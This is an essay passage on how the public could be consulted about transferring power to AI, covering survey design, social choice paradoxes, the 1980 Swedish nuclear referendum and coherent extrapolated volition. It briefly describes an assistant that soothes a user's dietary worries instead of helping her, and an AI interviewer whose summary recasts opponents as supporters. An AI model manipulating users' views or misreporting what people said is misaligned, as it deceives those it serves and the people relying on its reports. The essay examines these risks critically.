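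Hearing from several sources helps correct one-sided information, because an opponent can supply what an advocate leaves out. Pollsters can check fairly easily whether respondents have heard the other side by asking them for the best argument against their view. But AI assistants from three companies may not be independent sources if all three companies want permission to build superintelligence. At least one source should have no interest in the outcome, or an opposing interest.

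An influencer's stake in the outcome is a weaker criterion by itself. Politicians have a stake in persuading people to elect them, and nurses have one in persuading people to fund hospitals. But a stake does give us a reason to check whether the influencer left anything out, especially when success would make the influencer impossible to remove.

Finally, people could be told how their opinion was influenced and asked whether they still hold it. This resembles the test of reflective endorsement used for adapted preferences and has the same weakness, since whatever changed the opinion may also have changed the person's standards for judging it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman asks an assistant to help her eat well, but it gradually soothes her worries instead. She ends up content with her diet and the assistant, though her earlier self would have been horrified. It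 would be better to ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, without telling them which opinion will result. Someone might agree to a month of debate between advocates but refuse a month with one company's chatbot. If they approve of the process both before and after it, there is good reason to consider the new opinion their own.

No single criterion is enough, but for a lasting arrangement the most important is probably whether people heard a competent case against it from someone outside the AI industry. If they did and still favour handover months later, the fact that an AI first suggested the idea is a poor reason to ignore them.

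### When AI gathers the opinions

AI systems can also conduct the consultation by interviewing people, sorting their comments into themes and drafting statements that opposing groups might accept. Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud assess such tools in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). They start from the history of opinion polling, which suggests that preferences depend on the setting in which people are asked, and that no instrument simply records them. They think AI can help the public discover where it agrees and make sense of what people have said. They warn against using AI to make binding decisions or to justify a decision after the fact, and they see a risk that its use could contribute to gradual disempowerment.

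An AI system that interviews people and summarises their answers can distort their opinions, which matters especially when the subject is AI's own power. Suppose 4,000 people tell an AI interviewer what they think about handover to AI, and the system summarises their comments as "broad support, with concerns about safeguards". That summary may present the 900 people who said "never" as people with concerns. If the interviewer followed up with "What would make you more comfortable with it?", many of them will have named a condition, which sounds like acceptance. To catch this, human readers could sort a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts without seeing the AI's summary, and participants could vote on whether the summary represents them. Using a second system from a different developer would be a cheaper check, though the two might make the same mistakes.

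### Safeguards for a survey about AI

Pollsters can reduce these problems, though each precaution costs money or leaves something out.

- Take baselines before exposure. The 2021 wave of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey came before ChatGPT's release and can serve as one for views on AI rights. Later changes could still have causes other than chatbots.
- Compare people with and without exposure, choosing at random who gets which. If 55% of an assistant's users favour shared rule and 45% of other people do, the assistant may have persuaded its users, or enthusiasts may have been readier to sign up. Researchers could pay volunteers to go without assistants for two months, or assign them assistants that argue for different sides.
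- Verify respondents. A pollster can draw names from postal addresses, interview some people face to face, and use several detection tests, changing them often. Zhang and colleagues show why it is also necessary to try the tests on known humans, since people they met in person often failed some of the tests that researchers might have relied on.
- Record what the assistants say. Auditors can put the survey's questions to the most popular ones every week and publish the answers, so that a change in tone shows up before the next poll.
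- Ask again after six months without a campaign. On the evidence so far, most of the effect of a single conversation will have gone by then.

Unexposed comparison groups will become harder to find. People who never use an assistant still read articles that AI helped to write and talk to friends who use one every day, so eventually researchers may only find people who are less exposed. Baseline surveys on handover and shared rule are worth running soon, because nobody will be able to collect a baseline later.

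## Combining answers when there are more than two options

Suppose a pollster has answers from 1,000 verified people who heard both sides and gave the same answers six months later. If she offered two arrangements, she can report which one more people chose. With three or more, the same answers can produce different winners depending on how she counts them. Seth Baum listed this step, called aggregation, among the ethical choices that no survey can avoid.

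### One set of answers, different winners

Take three arrangements: tool (T), in which AI stays under permanent human control; partnership (P), in which humans and AI share rule; and handover (H). Respondents rank them as follows.

| Share of respondents | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | T | P | H |
| 35% | H | P | T |
| 25% | P | T | H |

If we count only first choices, T leads with 40% and P comes last. But P beats T one-on-one by 60 to 40, because people who want handover would rather have partnership than keep AI as a tool. P also beats H by 65 to 35. An option that beats every other option one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner, after the marquis who proved the jury theorem.

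Other common rules also produce different winners. A runoff drops the option with the fewest first choices, which is P. Its supporters' votes go to T, and T beats H by 65 to 35. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. For every 100 respondents, P gets 125 points, T gets 105 and H gets 70, so P wins.

The pollster can even make H win a first-choice poll without changing anyone's mind. If she splits T into control by governments and control by companies, and T's supporters divide 22 to 18, H leads with 35%, although 65% of respondents rank it last. First place also means less when there are more options, because a smaller share can be enough to win. With 12 scenarios, as in Tegmark's 2017 survey, one could come first with 9%.

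P has the best claim in this example because no majority prefers either alternative to it. But its lead deserves some suspicion, since "partnership" is a pleasant word for an arrangement that few respondents could describe, and people may rank it second because they have no clear objection to it.

### A majority against every option

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 35% of respondents want humans to keep as much power as possible and rank T>P>H. Another 33% care most about fairness to AI systems and rank P>H>T. The remaining 32% think AI would govern best but fear divided authority more than human rule, so they rank H>T>P.

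| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| T against P | T wins, 67 to 33 |
| P against H | P wins, 68 to 32 |
| H against T | H wins, 65 to 35 |

Every respondent has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever arrangement a government picks, about two-thirds of the public would prefer a particular alternative. If the government held two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, whoever set the order would decide the outcome. Starting with T against P leads to H, starting with P against H leads to T, and starting with H against T leads to P.

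A larger sample would not remove the problem. With 1,000 respondents, chance could easily explain T's lead in first choices (35% to 33% and 32%), but not majorities of two to one.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a condition under which majority comparisons cannot form a cycle. The options here can be placed on a line from most human power to most AI power, in the order T, P, H. If everyone has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side, and the number of voters is odd, majority comparisons always give a consistent ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. The first example fits this pattern, and its median voter favours P. A quick check with three options is whether some option is nobody's last choice. The cycle fails this check because each option is last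 for about a third of respondents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) cites evidence from List and colleagues that discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to a common line, which is another reason to use deliberative polls. But discussing AI could have the opposite effect. Participants who had thought only about human power might start to consider what humans owe to digital minds, and two conflicting concerns make cycles possible.

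### What Arrow's theorem shows

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a collective one without such trouble. He set five conditions.

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
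- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever anyone else wants.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In 1951 he published a proof that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority comparison fails the second condition, as the cycle shows. The Borda count fails the last, which also lets people manipulate it. In the first example, suppose 25 of the 40 T supporters per hundred pretend to like P least. Nobody has changed how they rank T against P, but P drops to 100 points and T wins with 105. If all 40 do it, however, H wins with 110, the result they least want. Borda reportedly replied to such worries that he had designed his scheme for honest people. Survey respondents have little reason to lie while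 nobody acts on their answers, but they would have a reason if a government promised to act on them.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet all five conditions for every set of rankings people might have, but the rankings they actually have may cause no difficulty. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the political scientist William Riker's 1982 conclusion that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. It also doesn't make all rules equally bad, since a dictatorship and a Borda count each break one condition and nobody would think them equally fair. And it covers only rules that use rankings. If people instead grade each option on a shared scale from "excellent" to "terrible", choosing the option with the highest median grade satisfies suitably reworded versions of all five conditions. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that grading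 changes the nature of voting. But people must use the grades alike, because the impossibility returns if one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable".

Because of Riker's argument, anyone who says "the public wants T" should also say which rule produced T and whether other reasonable rules give the same result.

AI developers face a similar problem when they train models on the judgements of many people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that the theory of collective choice should help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how developers combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that some training methods violate desirable conditions for combining judgements. Most of this work concerns how a chatbot should answer,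 where different users can have different models. But if developers combine people's views into a single constitution for a model, and that constitution settles when an AI system must obey humans, the method of combining views helps determine the human–AI arrangement.

### A mild majority and a minority with everything to lose

Rankings leave out how much people care. Suppose that under partnership, AI systems would manage land and water and flood a valley to generate power. Of 1,000 people, 900 would gain a slightly shorter working week. The 100 who live in the valley would lose their homes and have nobody to appeal to. Partnership would beat human control by 900 to 100.

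If 900 people each gain 2 units of well-being and 100 people each lose 50, the total gain is 1,800 and the total loss is 5,000. Whenever 90% of people gain and 10% lose, the total loss exceeds the total gain only if each loser loses more than nine times what each winner gains.

Arrow saw no sense in adding one person's well-being to another's. Amartya Sen later proved that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless we can also compare one person's feelings with another's. A survey that asks for a score out of ten cannot easily make that comparison, because one respondent's 8 may be another's 5, and people who expect the scores to count can exaggerate by answering 10. Some stakes are easier to compare, because an official can establish who would lose a home or a vote without measuring anyone's feelings.

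Even perfect measurement would not protect the valley. If the shorter week were worth 6 units to each of the 900, the total gain would be 5,400, and adding up gains and losses would favour the flood. Someone who thinks the residents have a right to their homes believes that the majority may not take those homes just because it gains more in total, even if the residents' loss has been counted correctly. Christiano similarly holds that majorities may not override democratic and basic liberal rights.

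The same preferences can also call for different decisions depending on what they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a transfer from Peter, who is rich, to Paul, who is poor. Paul favours it and Peter opposes it. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences would be the same, but the transfer would take from the poor to give to the rich. A poll that recorded only preferences would give the same result in both cases.

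Sen showed in 1970 that individual rights can conflict even with unanimous preferences. Suppose Ann and Bea are neighbors, and only one of them can have an AI system to run her household. Ann disapproves of such systems and would prefer that neither home have one, but she would rather have it herself than let impressionable Bea have it. Bea wants the system, but she would enjoy watching Ann live with it even more. If each woman decides for her own home, neither having it beats Ann having it, and Bea having it beats neither having it. Yet both women prefer Ann having it to Bea having it, so the rankings form a cycle. A government that always protects private choices will therefore sometimes have to reject something everyone prefers.

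### Sweden's three ways to end nuclear power

Sweden held an advisory referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980. Six reactors were running, and others were finished or under construction. The official results are in Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980).

| Option | What the ballot proposed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Use at most twelve reactors, and phase them out as fast as jobs and prosperity allow | 18.9% |
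| Line 2 | The same text, with additions on the back that included energy saving and public ownership of nuclear plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Start no more reactors, and close the six in service within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | | 3.3% |

Line 2 led Line 3 by 22,433 votes out of almost 4.8 million. If just over that many Line 2 voters had chosen Line 1 instead, Line 3 would have come first, even though the same number of Swedes would have voted to use twelve reactors.

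Observers drew opposite conclusions from the vote. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum written twelve days later, added Lines 1 and 2 together and reported that voters had accepted expansion by 58% to 39%. Bergenäs, in *Sweden reverses nuclear phase out*, described the same referendum as a rejection of nuclear power. Both readings are defensible, because all three options, including the two that allowed expansion, promised to end nuclear power eventually. Together they won 96.7% of the vote. The ballots also didn't record second choices. Line 1 voters probably preferred Line 2 to Line 3, which would mean a majority preferred Line 2 to Line 3, but this is an inference from the wording of the options.

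Parliament followed the text that Lines 1 and 2 shared. According to Regeringen's *Kärnkraften* (2010), a later government bill, Parliament allowed twelve reactors and added that the last should close by 2010. The ballot text for Lines 1 and 2 did not include that date. *Historien om avveckling som inte blev av* (2017), by the environmental group Milkas, traces it to a motion by the Social Democrats, who had sponsored Line 2. Thirty years after the vote, DW's *Power on* (2010) nevertheless said the referendum had ordered a phase-out by 2010.

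Parliament dropped the deadline in 1997. Two reactors at Barsebäck closed, in 1999 and 2005. In 2009 the governing parties agreed to let companies replace old reactors, and in June 2010 parliament approved this by 174 votes to 172. In June 2026 the government announced that it would take a 60% stake in a company planning three new reactors. By then six of the original twelve had shut (Hürriyet Daily News, *Swedish gov't to take direct stake in new nuclear reactors*). The incoming coalition agreed in November to keep the focus on nuclear power (Cunnane, 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*).

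Swedish governments could delay the phase-out for years and still claim to be following the voters, because Lines 1 and 2 made its pace depend on the need for electricity. Permitting replacement reactors in 2010 was harder to reconcile with a promise to phase out nuclear power, though by then nobody under 48 had been old enough to vote in the referendum. A poll on AI could produce a similar mandate if "transfer authority to AI gradually, as safety allows" came first, and whoever judged what safety allowed would then decide almost everything.

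### What a survey needs to collect

Respondents should rank every arrangement, including never building superintelligence, which the examples above left out for simplicity. Four options have only 24 possible orders without ties, and most people can rank four things. The pollster can then publish every one-to-one comparison and show whether there is a cycle.

Surveys should ask about whole arrangements as well as their parts. Suppose a third of the public wants AI to run only the courts, another third only the economy, and the rest only defence. If asked about each area separately, two-thirds would want humans in charge of it. Combining the three majorities gives human control of everything, which nobody chose.

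Rankings don't show whether a second choice is welcome or barely tolerable, so respondents should rate each option too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports both choices and ratings from 14,239 people in seven countries. When respondents chose between proposals for regulating AI, proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. But even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. A reader who saw only the choices could have inferred that people who preferred safety found the alternative unacceptable.

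An average rating can still hide a minority that finds an option intolerable. If two-thirds of respondents give an arrangement 6 out of 7 and one-third give it 1, the average is 4.3, which is also above the midpoint. The survey therefore needs a separate question about outright rejection, such as whether a government would have any right to impose the arrangement. Those who say no should be asked what they would lose. The results for the first example might look like this.

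| Arrangement | First choice | Wins one-to-one against | Find it acceptable | Reject it outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 40% | H | 65% | 30% |
| P | 25% | T and H | 80% | 10% |
| H | 35% | Neither | 35% | 60% |

Here P looks like a reasonable compromise, unless the 10% who reject it are the people in the valley. The pollster should announce her counting rule before the interviews, because anyone who has seen the rankings can pick the rule that gives the winner they want.

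## Using idealized preferences in place of expressed ones

Even a fair counting rule includes preferences that rest on mistakes. Suppose a woman ranks handover first because she thinks people could take power back whenever they liked. If she is wrong, her answer supports an arrangement she would reject if she knew more. Some philosophers would therefore replace expressed preferences with idealized ones, which would leave out mistakes like hers.

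In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds one. The diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A without telling him has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. A government that enacted handover based on the woman's answer would treat her in much the same way.

### What a better-informed self would want

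Full-information accounts of well-being apply this idea about boxes to whole lives. On these accounts, something is good for a person because she would want it if she fully understood her options.

The philosopher Peter Railton gave one of the best-known accounts of idealized preferences in 1986. He describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would make him worse, and clear fluids would help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who has Lonnie's character but knows everything relevant about his body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. We then ask what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what he would want for himself, because someone who knows everything has different needs and would have no use for a guidebook, for example.

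David Lewis's account (1989) differs in two ways. He looks at what people would want to want, so an addict's craving doesn't make the drug valuable if he wishes he didn't crave it. His ideal condition is also the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with a thing, which takes more than knowing facts about it. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis thought this matched how people already deliberate. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more afterwards. A survey briefing on handover would fall well short of this standard, because a respondent can read every fact in it without picturing an ordinary day under AI rule.

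### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders managed to control its goals. He did not trust any list of moral principles, including his own. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work as follows.

1. Model the mind of every living person, in as much detail as the task requires.
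2. Estimate what each person would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes she were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would conclude that Fred's volition does not include the murder.
3. Estimate how these people would influence one another as they developed, since nobody forms her values alone.
4. Judge how far to trust each result. Yudkowsky names three problems: "spread" (the person's future wishes are unpredictable), "muddle" (they contradict one another) and "distance" (her present self would find them hard to understand).
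5. Act only on wishes that cohere across humanity.
6. Ask whether people extrapolated in this way would prefer a different procedure, and if so, replace this one.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Stopping something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will adore cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, Yudkowsky thinks this is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. It probably is a reason, though, to prevent anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. Where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should keep options open. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should call a programmer or shut itself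 down safely.

He was unsure about much of this. Two days after writing the essay, he thought the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the starting procedure, because they could make that procedure too hard to replace. He refused to add a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He admitted that 80% of humanity, even after extrapolation, might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He would not alter the procedure to rule this out, but the programmers could shut down the AI before it began running permanently. They could also let a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and decide whether the AI should proceed.

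Yudkowsky hasn't abandoned the idea, but he no longer recommends it for a first attempt. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page he edited with others, last updated in 2023, describes it as the ideal task for a superintelligence whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it. It recommends that the first such AI do something limited that gets humanity out of immediate danger. Rival groups might agree in advance to attempt coherent extrapolated volition afterwards.

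Arbital adds a check against a selfish majority. The extrapolated selves of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, would vote yes or no on the result for all humanity. If they voted no, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would disregard everyone else. The contributors' extrapolated selves would then vote again. If they voted no a second time, the AI would shut down safely, and its builders would rethink what to do or turn to a fallback they had already agreed on.

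In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in one way of settling disagreements. In this scheme, people's representatives bargain over the future, and if talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the future everyone else wants is good. If talks fail, the other 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. They would therefore surrender the whole future to the 1% in return for a promise not to build hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not competent to implement the scheme.

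### Comparing lives from the inside

Rosati (1995) uses the term "Ideal Advisor" views for theories like Railton's, and describes them as attempts to replace our limited perspectives with a bird's-eye view of all the lives we might lead. She doubts that such a view exists. A person needs something like a nun's faith to know what her life is like for her, and a gambler's appetite for risk to know what his life is like for him. No one can have both characters at once.

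David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person could not compare possible lives fairly by living them one after another, because memories of the first would affect how she experienced the second. Having an adviser forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end, would not work for lives that depend on ignorance of the alternatives. Life in an isolated religious community, for example, looks different to someone who also remembers Paris. Comparing self-government with AI rule raises the same difficulty. Someone who remembers voting can't know how it feels never to have thought of governing oneself, and someone born under AI rule can't know what she has lost.

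Rosati also argues, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has absorbed thousands of lives may be so changed that the original person has no reason to care about the advice. Loeb (1995) finds the same weakness in Railton's theory. He argues that Railton takes the demand for knowledge seriously only by weakening the link between a person's good and her own motives.

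The best reply is to idealize people less. People compare lives they can't fully know whenever they decide whether to have children, and someone who has talked to parents and looked after a baby for a week is better placed to decide than someone who has done neither. A reader commenting on the Arbital page proposes limiting the improved self to knowledge and skills that the actual person could gain with enough time and resources. The reader is responding to another of Sobel's worries, that a perfect adviser might find ordinary human life so inferior that it would recommend death. Such limits make the adviser recognisable, but with them we can no longer claim that one standpoint determines which life is best. For a survey, they support only a better briefing and perhaps a conversation with people who have lived under different governments.

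### Why knowing more should confer authority

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that people who think desires make things good lack the natural reason for idealizing them, which is that a better procedure is more likely to get the right answer. We service a watch because there is a correct time and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. If the reading on my watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right and I would have no reason to service it. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good for me, it is unclear why a hypothetical person's wants should count for more than mine. Enoch suspects that idealizing theories either assume a standard of value that doesn't depend on desire or add the idealization merely to avoid embarrassing results.

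Sobel, despite his earlier objections to full-information accounts, thinks there is a better explanation. A desire based on a false picture of something is a poor guide to how much the person would value the thing itself. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best vary the order of the samples and let her cleanse her palate between them, so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier. They do this without assuming that any flavour is the correct one to like.

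Idealization seems a good answer for milk, ice cream and false beliefs about whether handover is reversible. It is less helpful for the choice among human–AI arrangements as a whole. Sobel defends it as an account of well-being, but a respondent may already know that AI rule would make her comfortable and still reject it because she thinks nobody should hold power that others can't remove. A more vivid sense of that comfort would not correct any mistake of hers. Also, in the ice cream test a real person tastes the samples and says which she prefers, whereas with coherent extrapolated volition an AI reports what somebody who does not exist would have said.

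### When the order of learning matters

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, accepts that people can be wrong about what they value, but doubts that there is a single correct way to idealize them. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, for reasons it can't explain to him, and tells him that making happy puppies instead would be a terrible error. It may have seen something precious, or learning so much may have made it alien to him. He also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. It is hard to say whether a proper idealization would include reading it, because an altruist would disapprove of the book before reading it and approve of it afterwards.

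Full information may not produce one answer, because the result can depend on the order in which a person learns things. Suppose Maya rates handover on a scale from −10 (firmly against) to +10 (firmly for) and starts at 0. She will spend one year in a town that an AI system governs well, which moves her view 60% of the way towards +10, and another on a council whose members argue and settle things themselves, which moves it 60% of the way towards −10. She ends at −3.6 if the town comes first and at +3.6 if the council does.

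| Order | After the first year | After the second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run town, then council | +6 | 6 + 0.6 × (−10 − 6) = −3.6 |
| Council, then AI-run town | −6 | −6 + 0.6 × (10 + 6) = +3.6 |

Maya learns the same things in both cases but ends up on opposite sides. Repeating the two years would not settle her view, which would keep swinging between about −4.3 and +4.3. The order would make no difference if she simply added up evidence of equal weight, but experience often changes how people interpret what comes next. Ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 different orders.

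Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the correct procedure. The first is to specify it without reference to the person's attitudes, but the facts don't determine how much weight to give intuition or theoretical simplicity. The second is to use the procedure the person now favours, but people are as conflicted about how to reflect as about anything else, and can be wrong about it. The third is to use the procedure she would favour once idealized, which is circular. It also rules out very few procedures, since a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing. At each stage, Carlsmith finds himself wanting another check. If ten copies of him were to think for a thousand years, he would wonder why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

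There are two good replies. One is that most reasonable procedures may give the same answer to many questions, if not all. Carlsmith allows this, noting that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on the same hope and acts only where extrapolations agree. In Arbital's example, however long they reflected, nearly everyone would still object to being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The other reply, from a comment on Carlsmith's essay, is to idealize in small steps, with the person approving each one before taking the next. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable.

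Neither reply is likely to produce an answer about handover. Maya's two orders produce no agreement, so an AI that waited for agreement would leave the question open and somebody else would have to decide it. Small steps keep a person in control of her own reflection, but different series of steps could lead Maya to different conclusions even if she approved every step. Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point choose which of their possible selves to listen to, and no hypothetical self can make that choice for them.

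### What is good for someone and who may decide

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be within a theory of a person's good. The difference between any such theory and a licence to overrule that person is even larger.

Railton may be right that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. If Lonnie hears this and still asks for milk, a nurse may argue with him, but she may not force him to drink clear fluids. An idealized self is in effect another expert, whose claim to authority rests on having once been the person it would overrule. Estlund's reply to rule by experts, that knowing better does not by itself entitle anyone to rule, therefore applies here too.

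Yudkowsky agrees about human helpers. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He argues this because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for others' own good. He thinks a superintelligence might have neither fault, so different precautions would apply to it. He also denies that the result would have any moral authority, and says he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. He sees the procedure as an attempt to give humanity emergency help without letting the programmers impose their own values.

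His idea of distance suggests a problem for anyone who would use idealized preferences to override a survey majority. When the distance is short, a person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once somebody explained it, so officials can explain it and ask her again without needing to overrule her. When the distance is long, explanation fails, and she has only the extrapolator's word that the wish is hers. In intermediate cases, she would need months of education and argument, which is a reason to offer them to people.

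Some cases avoid this dilemma. Doctors must guess what an unconscious patient would want, parents overrule small children, and a sudden emergency might leave no time to explain. None of these cases resembles a planned, permanent transfer of power over conscious adults. Idealized preferences are easier to justify as a reason to warn people. If there were good evidence that people would later be horrified by something they now favour, it would be reasonable to stop and tell them so, and a mistaken warning would usually do less damage than a mistaken transfer of power.

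### A result nobody can check

Suppose a company announces that although 58% of the public opposes handover, its AI has calculated that 70% would favour it on full reflection. The claim could be correct, the AI could have made an error, or the company could have adjusted the method until it gave the answer it wanted. The public could not tell which from the announcement, whereas losing candidates in an election can demand a recount to check the result.

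Letting people inspect the result creates a different problem. In an Arbital thought experiment, ancient Greeks build such an AI and are horrified that the future it proposes has no glorious deaths in battle. If they can override the result, they will enforce the prejudices the procedure was meant to get past, but if they can't look at it, a programming error could destroy them. The page suggests a compromise in which one person sees the result and signals only whether to proceed, perhaps from a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. This limits the programmers' temptation to meddle, but everyone else must trust a stranger's yes or no. Yudkowsky also thought the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. He may be right, but people who object would then be bound by a decision without being told the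 reasons for it.

Whoever runs the procedure also gains power before it produces anything, because they decide whose minds to model, what counts as knowing more and when to stop. Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He would forbid programmers to adjust a running system, but would let them switch it off and try a different version, up to about three times. Arbital's later check gives contributors a veto over everyone else. It restricts the first extrapolation to people now alive partly because animals, aliens and the dead are not around to withdraw their support. That is a sensible way to avoid a fight, but it protects those who can cause trouble, who may not be those with the most at stake. A commenter on the page lists rival proposals, such as weighting people by their present influence or including future generations, and doubts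 that any of them is the obvious point of agreement.

The builders might not keep control of the system. *SIAI CV critique* argues that the US government would understand the military importance of true AI and take the system over from a small group like the Singularity Institute. Officials could then present whatever they liked as humanity's considered wish.

Arbital's main defence of extrapolating everyone's preferences equally is that this is about the least obnoxious thing a superintelligence's builders could do. It is probably less obnoxious than installing their own values. But builders can also ask people what they want, give them time to think and accept a refusal, which would be less obnoxious still.

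### Principles that people who disagree can accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. An AI that enforced one group's moral theory would dominate everyone else, even if the theory were true. Gabriel's approach does not involve working out anyone's hidden wishes.

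Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different worldviews support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or deliberation. In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling put more emphasis on fair processes. They argue that people affected by an AI system are owed a justification for how it behaves, and that its maker's intentions alone can't provide one.

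The veil of ignorance is also an idealization, since people actually know their own position in society. But it doesn't require a secret model of anyone's mind, and any citizen can go through the reasoning and dispute any step they think fails. For example, someone who might turn out to be a poor farmer, a shareholder in an AI company or a digital mind would have good reason to reject an arrangement that left her no way to challenge her rulers.

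A weakness of Gabriel's approach is that people also disagree about fairness. Some may think it unfair to deny digital minds a vote, while others may think it unfair to let them outvote the people who made them. Human rights may rule out slavery and massacre but leave open whether humans should share power with digital minds or keep permanent control. Such principles are therefore more useful for excluding arrangements than for choosing one.

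Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that even idealized preferences are the wrong target. A ranking omits the reasons and values behind it, and some values may not be comparable on one scale. A woman who ranks permanent human control above shared rule may fear AI, or may think that ruling ourselves is part of human dignity. Proof that AI was safe would remove only the first reason. They also deny that rational agents must act as if they were maximising a single score. They would have AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed, rather than one person's preferences or everyone's combined preferences.

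This works well for an AI tutor or medical assistant, since people already have detailed expectations of teachers and nurses. It is less useful for handover, where the dispute is about whether the role of AI ruler should exist. Their criticism still applies to surveys and is another reason to ask people why they chose an arrangement.

### Giving people time to reflect

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity could idealize its own preferences. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that once people are reasonably safe from extinction, they should hold a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, before taking any irreversible step that would shape the whole future. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends a similar ideal of a world that keeps its options open and lets people argue and experiment with different ways of living. This process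 would preserve the value of delay, and its results would be much easier to check than an AI's calculation, because the people whose views changed could explain why.

It would also avoid treating one order of learning as the correct one. In a free society, some people would live in Maya's AI-run town first, others would serve on the council first, and they could compare notes. Their conclusions would still depend partly on history, and after a few generations the people reflecting would no longer be the ones who answered the original survey.

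The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need something like a world government to stop anyone from acting before the reflection ended. Such a government might be hard to remove and might prefer that the reflection never end. It would be safer to have a looser version in which countries prohibited a few irreversible acts, such as handover, and otherwise let people live as they chose. Even this would require enforcement, and AI systems that advised people for centuries could influence their conclusions as much as any persuader in a nine-minute chat.

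More recent work is less optimistic that reflection will produce agreement. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would both reach the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They are more hopeful about bargains that give people with different values much of what matters most to each of them, but warn that threats could ruin such bargains, as in Cederborg's example. MacAskill has also proposed aiming for "viatopia", his word for a society well placed to steer itself towards a very good future without having settled what that future is. On this approach, a survey could ask people which conditions for reflection they want to protect, such as free speech and the power to change course, without having to ask which final arrangement they prefer.

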